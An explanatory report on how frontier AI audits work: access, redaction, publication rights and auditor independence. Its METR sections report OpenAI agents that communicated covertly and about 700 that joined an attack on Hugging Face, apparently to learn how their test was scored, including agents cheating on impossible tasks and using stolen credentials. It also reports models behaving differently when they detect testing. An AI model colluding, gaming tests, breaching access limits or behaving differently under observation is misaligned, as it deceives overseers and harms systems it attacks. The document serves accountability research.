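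The best-known dispute over an audit used as publicity concerns HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates. The audit firm ORCAA reviewed HireVue's documentation and interviewed people inside and outside the company. Critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and of making people sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could read the report. The two complaints are more serious together because few people could check the company's claims against the report.

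pymetrics, whose hiring software the Northeastern University team audited, also drew criticism. In an open letter, researchers objected that it was marketing the work as a "third-party audit" when it had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors. That dispute was less serious because the auditors had published their methods and results in full, so anyone who distrusted the label could read the paper. When a company advertises an audit but won't release the report, customers should give the audit little weight.

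### What auditors report

Costanza-Chock and colleagues identified 438 people at 189 organisations for their study of AI auditing. They received 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had worked on an audit, and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They use "third party" more narrowly than most people do, to mean only auditors who have no contract with the company, and call auditors who have one "second parties".

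Even after agreeing to an audit, many companies would not promise to act on the findings. Of the 43 auditors who answered questions about what they lacked, 65% could not get the company to commit to fixing problems by a set date, and 53% had no power to require changes before launch. Four in five had recommended changes that the company never made. Fewer auditors lacked access to information: 42% lacked reports of harm from systems already in use, 40% lacked the system's outputs or decisions, and 35% lacked its technical inputs.

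Only 23% lacked access to the people who had built or deployed the system, the smallest figure on the list. The survey included auditors who worked inside the companies they audited and could presumably talk to their colleagues easily, so the figure may not conflict with Chiodo's emphasis on interviews as much as it seems to. None of these in-house auditors reported lacking data or technical access, compared with 58% of second parties and 50% of third parties.

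Confidentiality also limited what the survey could collect. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven supplied some documentation and four supplied results. Several said agreements with clients prevented them from sharing anything. Yet 82% supported in principle publishing results or at least some documentation.

These figures are a rough guide. Only 16 respondents called themselves second parties and 11 third parties, so a few different answers would have changed the comparison between them. Most respondents were in the United States, and the survey predates current audits of frontier developers. Auditors also have an interest in saying they need more power. The finding that companies often ignore recommendations is still useful, because anyone can check it by asking a company which of its last auditor's recommendations it carried out.

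*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) draws on 27 interviews with 35 people who conduct audits or build tools for them, at 24 organisations in North America and Europe. Difficulty getting data was among the most frequent complaints. One auditor at a civil society group said the people companies let in are usually those "willing to say nice things" about the technology.

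Even companies that shared data often didn't say how they had selected it or which version of a model it came from. Before granting access, some also made auditors explain what they planned to test, which gives a company time to prepare. A catalogue of 390 audit tools included only about a dozen that gave outsiders controlled access to company data or models, and for-profit companies had built three quarters of those.

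The two studies support each other less than they might seem to, because Deborah Raji co-wrote both and each relied on people its authors had found through their work in the field. One journalist whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed preferred to study a system's outputs from outside, calling inside access "a trap" because the company decides what a visitor sees.

### Blocking researchers who work from outside

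Companies can obstruct outside researchers, even though these researchers do not need an invitation to audit a system. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined software from the company Northpointe that scored defendants on how likely they were to reoffend. It found that the software wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than it did white defendants. Northpointe had not hired ProPublica and could not limit the audit's scope or keep the results private. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that audits of this kind, by researchers and civil society groups, are vital to overseeing AI.

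Companies can use legal threats to stop outside audits. Many outside researchers collect data with programs that visit a website automatically, which the site's terms of service often forbid. A journalist told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the biggest barrier was probably the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, because a company could argue that breaking its terms was a crime. In 2020 a federal court ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that research into algorithmic discrimination did not violate the law, but other courts had taken different views, and the journalist said the work still carried legal risk. Even without a lawsuit, a letter from a company's lawyers could be enough to stop a small newsroom or a university.

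Companies can also raise the price of data. One person told Ojewale and colleagues that Reddit and Twitter had begun charging heavily for the interfaces researchers used because AI developers were copying the sites to train their models. In that case the researchers lost access even though the platforms were not trying to stop audits. Researchers can write their own collection programs instead, but a journalist in the same study complained that these break all the time.

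A platform may have a good reason to ban automated data collection, such as protecting its users' privacy. To judge whether privacy is the real reason, researchers can check whether the platform enforces the ban equally against businesses that collect the same data, and whether it offers a safer way to do the research. The privacy argument is weak if the platform tolerates commercial collection and stops only its critics.

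### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Auditors depend on employees to answer their questions, and those employees can get into trouble for it. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation into how its agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently, as Forlini reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

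CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that a thorough investigation found the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", Chan reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI has not said publicly what each person did.

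The three give different accounts of their dismissals. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. Wang says the reason given was that she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni, who had been working with other companies to ensure that advanced models can still be monitored, believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

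Korbak, Wang and Balesni make their case most fully in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. According to the letter, Wang had permission to use the executive's inbox for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, and reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive message by accident. The letter also says that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and had discussed the work with senior executives and board members. All three deny leaking information about a harder-to-monitor model to the press.

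The main disagreement in Korbak's case is about how clear the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the letter says the investigation was unprecedented and the company was still working out its internal policies. If OpenAI is right, Korbak could have broken a rule while doing his job, and the company could have dismissed him while still supporting METR's work. By the letter's account, he was dismissed for something no rule had prohibited.

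"The way I communicated" could mean that he passed on protected information or that he was too frank. The dated policies and his messages to METR would probably show which, but neither is public. Wang's case appears to have little to do with auditors by either side's account, so it would be a mistake to treat all three dismissals as one attack on outside scrutiny.

Whoever is right, the dismissals could make OpenAI harder to audit. An employee who doesn't know why a colleague was dismissed may decide to tell auditors as little as possible. Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers have become afraid to speak, and ask the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. Auditors can look for changes in behaviour, such as staff who used to talk freely now answering only in writing or asking for a lawyer to attend. Before the first interview, it also makes sense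 to ask for the company's rules on talking to auditors.

The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much narrower access. The first has not happened, since METR is one of the four organisations in the November programme. The second concern is more plausible, because Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve the company before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others.

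A list of approved employees gives those on it some of the clarity the letter asked for. But it offers little to an employee who isn't on the list and has noticed a problem that no one thought to ask about. That person would have to tell the company before telling the auditor anything important.

### Who takes part voluntarily

Despite this dispute, OpenAI has cooperated with outside testers for some time. In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, it says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), it names METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes as partners, and says that assessors of its o3 model received early versions as well as the final candidates. It also says it reports their findings "where possible and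 relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant.

Anthropic's record is also strong, but for different reasons. It gave METR access for the autumn 2026 study, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised outside evaluators access comparable to what the company's own risk teams have. Both companies have done more than the law required, but each has kept some control over what the public learns.

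Participation across the industry is much less even. The EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* scores 16 companies on how well they kept voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The average score on third-party reporting was 34.4%. OpenAI scored 100% and eight companies scored zero, so the other eight, including OpenAI, must have averaged about 69%. Companies seem to have either taken this commitment fairly seriously or ignored it. The scores are only indirect evidence about audits, since a company can make it easy for outsiders to report problems without agreeing to an audit.

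In theory, voluntary audits could still expose the worst companies. If safe companies invite auditors in, customers can assume that those who refuse have something to hide, which gives the next-safest company a reason to take part too. Eventually only the worst companies would remain unaudited.

Customers can't be relied on to penalise a company that avoids a serious audit. They often don't notice whether a company has been audited, and those who do can't easily tell whether a company that refuses fears exposure or has a real concern about secrets. A careless company can also buy a shallow audit and advertise it as a thorough one. If a model mainly endangers people other than its customers, the customers may not care enough to leave.

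Taking part in an audit can also bring trouble that refusing avoids. METR's study found that AI was greatly speeding up Anthropic's research, and NPR reports that the finding caused alarm and led to calls for new regulation. Those calls may well be justified. But if AI had been speeding up a rival's research just as much, and the rival had let nobody measure it, the public would have had no comparable report to react to.

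## Agreeing access, confidentiality and the right to publish

An audit agreement settles, before the work begins, what the auditor may look at and what it may tell the public. There is no standard contract. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually give access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. METR describes the main terms of its work when it publishes the results, so its reports are the best evidence of what companies accept in practice.

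METR had unusually deep access for two of its 2026 studies. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* examined the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The other study, from autumn, looked at how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
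| Time inside the company | Six days, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August | Eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October |
| Team | Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group | The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff |
| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning; more than 70,000 messages and files that agents exchanged | Internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use; a private version of the company's risk report |
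| Interviews | Nine researchers in some depth | About fifteen |
| Main finding | About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how their test was scored | Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024–25 |
| What the company removed | Most word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, some figures and some details of training | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

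### Scope and time

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had encouraged the behaviour. This question proved useful because the test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way, and agents given an impossible task looked for ways to cheat.

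The agreement covered only the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI had already said publicly that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July. METR could not investigate either of these, or assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs. The report therefore explains one attack in detail but doesn't show whether OpenAI has dealt with the cause. This narrow scope was reasonable for a visit originally planned to last two days during a live investigation, but it would be much harder to defend in an annual audit.

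OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of its review. Every auditor should insist on this, since readers may otherwise assume that an auditor who doesn't criticise the safeguards has approved them. Brundage and colleagues also propose letting auditors adjust the scope as problems emerge.

The timetable needs similar flexibility. On its first two visits, METR worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out the gaps in its draft reports, and OpenAI invited it back. For the third visit, OpenAI searched more broadly for any agent that had interacted with the main message board, and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. METR substantially revised its report after each return visit. If the contract had ended after two days, the public would have received a report based on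 the first, narrower selection.

Usage limits can waste an auditor's time. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI initially let METR's analysis software process 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million and later to 400 million. If the transcripts averaged 5 million tokens each, processing all 1,300 once would take about 2 hours 40 minutes at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. Since each new question may require processing them again, the higher limit could let a team test dozens of ideas instead of a handful in a two-day visit. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

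### Four kinds of access

Auditors distinguish four kinds of access, and each supports different conclusions.

With **black-box access**, the auditor sends inputs to a system and sees the outputs, much as a customer does. One example is enough to prove that a model will do something dangerous, but this kind of testing can't prove that it never will, because the failure may depend on an input that nobody tried.

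**Grey-box access** adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words or the unedited reasoning it writes before answering. An auditor who sees only a refusal doesn't know what led to it, but the reasoning may show, for example, that the model noticed it was being tested.

**White-box access** gives the auditor the whole model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so the auditor can study its internal activity or retrain it. For example, a few hours of training might stop a model from refusing dangerous requests and expose knowledge that the refusals had hidden. That matters if someone could steal the model or get around its safeguards. But researchers still don't understand well how these models work internally, so even full access to the weights can't establish that a model is safe.

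**Outside-the-box access** covers everything around the model, such as training data, logs, internal test results, documents and staff. Auditors need it to see how the company built the model and how it responded to warnings. Without it, an auditor with a full copy of the weights might never learn that managers had overruled the safety team.

More intrusive access to the model isn't always more useful. METR had no access to the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. METR still reconstructed much of what happened from transcripts, messages and interviews, but it couldn't test whether the same model would attack again in slightly different circumstances.

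Black-box tests are also becoming harder to interpret. In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models respond differently depending on who the user appears to be, according to Krywko. The effects were small on average, but answers were more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had identified the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said this is no longer visible in newer models, so grey-box access is losing some of its value too.

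An auditor's methods depend heavily on what the company lets it see, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* says of AI evaluation generally. The company therefore has a good deal of influence over the result before the audit starts.

### How much access is enough?

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, says outside assessors may confirm a developer's own tests, examine the model by different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The last of these is barely an audit, since the Forum acknowledges that such work is less about evaluating claims than about designing tests for the company or adding staff at busy times. A company could therefore truthfully report a good deal of "third-party assessment" in which nobody checked its claims.

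The purpose of an assessment affects how much access the assessor needs. To repeat a developer's test, the assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules. The Forum says this is often difficult to arrange. An assessor using its own methods may manage with a representative version and existing documents, though the Forum accepts that a version with limited safety training could help. In all cases, the Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights.

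Brundage and colleagues want access to be deep as well as secure. The two positions are compatible if the auditor decides what is necessary. If the company decides, it has to guess what an investigation will need, and even a cooperative company can guess badly, as OpenAI's first selection of transcripts shows. A sensible agreement would let the auditor list the evidence it needs for each conclusion. The company could refuse an item if it gave a reason, and the auditor would then weaken or drop the affected conclusion.

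The auditor also needs a way to check that the company has supplied everything it promised. METR picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. If agents that wrote a tenth of the messages had been missing, about ten of the 100 would have had no match. METR concluded that its transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because OpenAI supplied both sets of data, the check could miss deliberate deception, since a company could remove the same agents from both. But it takes little effort and can catch careless or selective disclosure, and other auditors could use it wherever two sets of records should agree.

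Auditors can also interview staff as a check. The agreement should specify who chooses the interviewees, whether managers may attend and whether other employees may approach the auditor. At OpenAI, METR asked to speak to the researchers investigating the attack, who also explained how the company had compiled the data.

### Protecting the company's secrets

The more a company shares with an auditor, the more it can lose from a leak, and attackers target auditors too. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. A company is entitled to ask about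 an auditor's security before it shares anything valuable.

**On-site work** keeps the evidence on the company's premises and equipment. Auditors have used it more than any other strong protection on real frontier systems, including in both of METR's 2026 studies. It mainly protects files, since auditors still know any secrets they have read after they leave.

**Clean teams** deal with that problem by restricting secrets to a few people, who pass on only their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of an audit team see certain material on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Auditors already do something similar with unreleased models. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the most restricted level only the researchers directly involved know about a model, which they discuss by codename. But colleagues can't easily challenge a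 conclusion when they aren't allowed to see the evidence.

**Secure enclaves** are isolated computing environments where an auditor can run approved tests on a model without being able to copy it. They are the least proven of the main options for a full-sized model, because Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tried theirs only on small systems.

**Split audits** give different parts of the work to different organisations, so that none learns everything. OpenAI's November programme, with four outside organisations, has some of this effect, whether or not OpenAI intended it. But splitting an audit makes it easier to miss dangers that arise from a combination of faults. One team might find that a model sometimes tries to escape its test environment, and another that the environment is poorly monitored. Neither team might realise how serious the two findings are together.

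Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could summarise or analyse documents too sensitive for the auditor to read. Such summaries may be unreliable. At OpenAI, METR had far too many transcripts to read, so it relied on AI agents to analyse them. These agents overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. One described an attacking agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the behaviour was malicious. METR caught some of these errors by going back to the transcripts, which an auditor allowed to see only the summary couldn't do.

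A lower-tech alternative is for an employee to look at the material with the auditor. METR worked from 1.2 million entries in the store that the agents had used as a message board. It examined the other 18.8 million with the help of an OpenAI researcher, and they confirmed that these did not look like deliberate communication. This kept most of the data with OpenAI, but METR had to place some trust in the researcher.

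### Checking facts without softening the report

The company usually reads a draft before publication so that it can correct mistakes. Brundage and colleagues support this, provided the company doesn't gain undue influence over the conclusions. It is hard to keep corrections separate from such influence. After reading OpenAI's comments, METR made corrections and also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

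METR wrote that it knew its report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but its account is good evidence that an auditor can hold back because it needs companies to invite it again, even when no one has paid or threatened it.

One remedy is to publish a record of what changed. METR (2026) did this for two versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, meaning the danger that the model might secretly work against the people using it. METR published its review of each version, with an appendix explaining how the two reviews differed. Auditors could go further and publish the company's comments on their draft, with any secrets removed. A company could hardly object to readers seeing its factual corrections, and it might be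 less likely to ask for softer wording if readers would see that request too.

### Redaction

The terms of METR's 2026 studies of OpenAI and Anthropic let each company remove any non-public information from the published report. In return, METR could say whether the company had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR could therefore reach conclusions a company disliked, but the company could remove non-public evidence for them from the report.

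This worked fairly well at OpenAI. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others, marking them as such. The public version states at the top that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. A similar statement covers all four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

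The autumn study of Anthropic was a harder test of the arrangement because the company removed most of the key evidence. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some of the removed material hard even to describe without revealing it.

The redacted evidence affects how readers can interpret the published figures. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores to estimate that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Readers have to choose between these explanations without seeing the redacted evidence.

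Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is that the material could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, and such help could be dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart.

Access to the unredacted version benefits the public even when the public can't read it. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate only slightly under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but a reader would probably have assumed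 a speed-up well short of twofold. METR corrected that impression without publishing the private report.

A reviewer who sees both the redacted and unredacted versions of a report can judge whether the redactions change its argument. Anthropic allowed this from its first such exercise, sharing both drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In them, Anthropic argued that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. According to an AI-written summary by PulseAugur, METR also judged the risk low when it reviewed the later Opus 4.6 report, but called for deeper analysis. One of its concerns was that a model that detects it is being tested may behave better than usual.

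Companies can also withhold evidence without redacting anything. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report, on AI that automates AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a staff survey with problems in its sample size and question framing. METR added in an updated version of the review that the report contained no specific redactions to comment on, but relied substantially on internal evidence that Anthropic only summarised. METR did not assess whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. An agreement that covers only redactions would miss such omissions, so the auditor's right to say what is missing should also cover evidence that the company never put in its report.

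The agreement could also restrict the grounds for redaction. "Any non-public information" covers almost everything an auditor learns. According to UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute has argued for maximum transparency with "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would explain their purpose and methods but withhold hazardous details, such as test data on biological weapons or ways of getting round safeguards. Companies would also want to redact trade secrets. Even then, a short list of permitted grounds, with a written reason for each redaction, would make it easier to spot a company that was hiding embarrassing findings.

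### Publication and disputes

Even if an auditor has the right to publish, a company with unlimited time to review the draft can delay an unwelcome report until the model is obsolete. The agreement therefore needs a deadline for the company's comments, after which the auditor may publish. A dangerous flaw may justify a longer delay, but the agreement should limit that too.

The two sides also need a way to settle disagreements over redactions. METR and OpenAI tried to find wording that both could accept. Where they couldn't agree, OpenAI could keep the information out, and METR could tell readers that something important was missing. This approach is quick, and no third party has to see the confidential information. But a notice of missing evidence puts little pressure on the company if customers and regulators ignore it.

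Alternatively, an independent expert, acceptable to both sides and bound by the same confidentiality rules, could decide whether a passage needs to stay secret. This would take longer and add one more person who could leak the passage, so it would probably be worth doing only when a redaction affects a main conclusion.

### Embedding evaluators inside companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. To let outsiders verify a slowdown, he proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to the company's own risk teams' and the right to publish what they found. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

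Anthropic began a month later, announcing "employee-like access" for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

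An evaluator embedded in a company for months can follow up an odd result, learn whom to ask and see decisions while managers are still making them. A short-term visitor depends much more on what the company has prepared.

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, fears that the same closeness will make evaluators less critical. He told Krywko that evaluators get a badge and a desk and go for Friday drinks with the staff, and soon the people they are supposed to criticise are "almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

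Chiodo and Edwards also object to the redaction rights. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves them in its first proposal has already lost the argument on safety. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one", despite Amodei's promise about unfavourable findings.

Anthropic replies to the objection about secrecy that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. It would rather give evaluators deep access and let them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. To keep evaluators independent, it says they should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. This doesn't address Chiodo's worry, since friendships can form without financial ties.

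The evidence on capture is mixed so far. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR still published the awkward conclusion that the company's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, which counts against the idea that evaluators quickly become lenient. But capture could take years. METR's admitted caution in its OpenAI report points to a more immediate problem. METR wanted companies to keep inviting investigators, and an evaluator who works off-site has the same reason to be careful. Friendship was probably not the main reason for METR's caution, since the team had spent only six days at OpenAI.

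Practical safeguards could help with both problems. An auditor can rotate its embedded staff and have colleagues who have never worked at the company review the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. A legal right of access would do more to reduce auditors' fear of losing invitations, because the company could no longer withdraw access.

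Redaction looks like the harder problem. Amodei's rule forbids removing a finding because it is unfavourable, but a company could follow the rule and still redact nearly all the evidence for that finding as proprietary. Readers might then dismiss the published conclusion for lack of support.

Embedding evaluators can't make up for weak tests. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Transluce's results suggest that evaluators with employee-like access should also run tests from ordinary customer accounts, in case models behave more cautiously when the user appears to work for an AI company.

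### Safe harbours for researchers without an invitation

Most researchers will never get inside access to an AI company. They test public products instead, and can lose their accounts or face legal threats for doing so. A safe harbour is a promise by a company, or a law, that protects them from both if they act in good faith.

Researchers can lose their accounts because careful safety testing can look exactly like misuse. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack has to ask it to. OpenAI's automatic filters for cyberattacks interfered even with METR's analysis of the transcripts. OpenAI switched the filters off, which METR called "crucial" for its work. A graduate student with an ordinary account has nobody at the company to ask for such a change, and the company may close the account.

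Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports on a workshop that supported legal protections for third-party AI testing. In the keynote, Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, criticised a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Princeton CITP's account of the same workshop contrasts the legal protections for AI testing with those in software security, which offers a precedent.

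The main objection to a safe harbour is that attackers could pose as researchers. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only people who follow established good practice, and would design the protection so that victims can still claim for harm. A company might require researchers to report dangerous flaws privately first and not to touch other people's data. These conditions also need limits, because if researchers must get the company's approval for each project, the company can turn down its critics, and the safe harbour offers little more than an ordinary invitation.

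A company's promise of safe harbour is quicker to introduce than a law but weaker, because the company can withdraw it and it doesn't bind prosecutors or other businesses whose systems the test affects. Neither kind of safe harbour gives researchers access to internal documents, logs or unreleased models. Both mainly protect black-box testing, so they can help outsiders find faults in a public product but not learn what the company knew about them.

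## Choosing the auditor and deciding who pays

An auditor with good access and the right to publish may still hold back criticism if it depends on the company it is auditing. In most industries the company picks the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to rehire the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that they knew of no market in which the audited party did not hire the auditor directly. This arrangement gives auditors a reason to please their clients and allows auditor shopping, in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to give a favourable result.

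Frontier AI is heading the same way. The six companies that made pledges to the White House agreed to hire their auditors, so each will presumably choose and pay its own. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues had called for progress towards other payment models by the end of the year, before the sector grew much larger.

### Why a fixed fee is not enough

Every audit contract should pay the same whatever the auditor finds, but this protects only the current fee. Suppose an auditor charges $500,000 for a yearly audit and hopes to keep the client for five years. A critical report in the first year doesn't affect the $500,000 already agreed, but it could cost the auditor $2 million in later fees.

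A longer appointment would reduce the pressure on the auditor to please the company. If the company hired the auditor for all five years and gave up the right to dismiss it, the auditor could write a critical report in the first year without losing the fees for the remaining years. The pressure would return towards the end of the term, unless the contract also ruled out renewal.

Auditors who need future access to a company face the same pressure even when the company doesn't pay them, as METR's caution in its OpenAI report showed. Brundage and colleagues add that bad publicity after a critical report may make assessors more inclined to soften the next one.

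Even honest auditors can be biased. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that people find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. AI audits leave plenty of room for this bias. If a safeguard fails in 3% of tests, the auditor has to decide whether the weakness is minor or serious, and may sincerely settle on the answer the client prefers.

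### How many clients an auditor needs

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argued that large audit firms have more reason to be honest than small ones because they have more to lose. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, explain the reasoning. An auditor learns about a client during the first audit, which makes later audits cheaper. Auditors competing for a new client therefore bid low, sometimes below cost, and expect to recover the money in later years. The client can then put pressure on the auditor by threatening to leave before it has earned those later profits. But an auditor caught hiding a fault for one client could lose the future profits from all the others too, so those profits act as a "collateral bond" that the auditor forfeits if it cheats.

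A simplified version shows how the number of clients matters. An auditor has N equally valuable clients, and one of them wants it to hide a serious fault. If the auditor reports the fault, that client leaves and N − 1 remain. If it conceals the fault, it keeps all N clients unless someone exposes it, in which case it loses them all. Call the probability of exposure d. The auditor can then expect to keep N × (1 − d) clients on average, so concealment pays if

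N × (1 − d) > N − 1, which simplifies to d < 1/N.

Concealment is profitable for an auditor only if the chance of exposure is below the client's share of the auditor's business. That threshold is 25% for an auditor with four equal clients and 1% for one with a hundred.

This result depends on several assumptions:

- The clients are equally valuable.
- Honesty always loses the client and never attracts new ones.
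- Exposure drives away every client but brings no fines or lawsuits.
- The chance of exposure doesn't depend on the auditor's size.
- The auditor cares only about money.

The threshold can change a lot with the assumptions. For an auditor with four clients, it falls from 25% to 10% if exposure would also bring a lawsuit costing as much as six clients are worth. It rises to 50% if exposure would drive away only two of the four clients. The second case is realistic where companies want a lenient auditor, since a reputation for leniency may attract business.

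Simunic and Stein were not fully convinced by DeAngelo's argument. They pointed out that nobody had shown auditing has a significant learning curve, and they found the link between an auditor's size and its chance of discovering a fault very vague. The simplified version has a similar gap, because it assumes the auditor has already found the fault. An auditor can also please a client by not looking very hard, which is more difficult to expose.

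Frontier AI has few developers, which strengthens an auditor's incentive to conceal problems. If one auditor had all six of the companies that made pledges to the White House as equal clients, it would gain from concealment if the chance of exposure was below about 17%. If three auditors had two clients each, the threshold would be 50%. An auditor with a single client would gain unless exposure was certain. Exposure may also be unlikely, because the evidence is confidential and few outsiders could check the work. Since there is no quick way to create more frontier developers, it may be easier to raise the chance of exposure, for instance by having someone inspect the auditors' work.

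### Limits on fees from one client

Some professions limit the share of income an auditor may receive from one client. Brundage and colleagues say the usual benchmark is 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. If all clients pay the same, an auditor needs at least ten to meet a 10% cap and seven to meet a 15% cap. An auditor that served only the six White House companies would exceed both caps, because at least one company would provide 16.7% or more of its fees.

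Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that frontier AI may need a higher cap. Auditors could also take on other clients, but a firm would have to earn $4.5 million from them to keep a $500,000 frontier audit within 10% of its income. That is equivalent to 500 of SOMA's $9,000 bias audits in New York.

A big accounting firm could easily meet the cap and still have a small AI team that relies on one large client. The team's jobs and bonuses would depend on that client even though the firm's survival wouldn't. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) compared how much American accounting firms and their local offices depended on individual clients, using the clients' sales as a stand-in for the fees they paid. The largest client of each "Big Five" firm made up less than 0.2% of the firm's total, while the average client of a local office that did the audits made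 up about 8% of the office's. An Australian auditing standard accordingly applied its 15% rule of thumb to each office.

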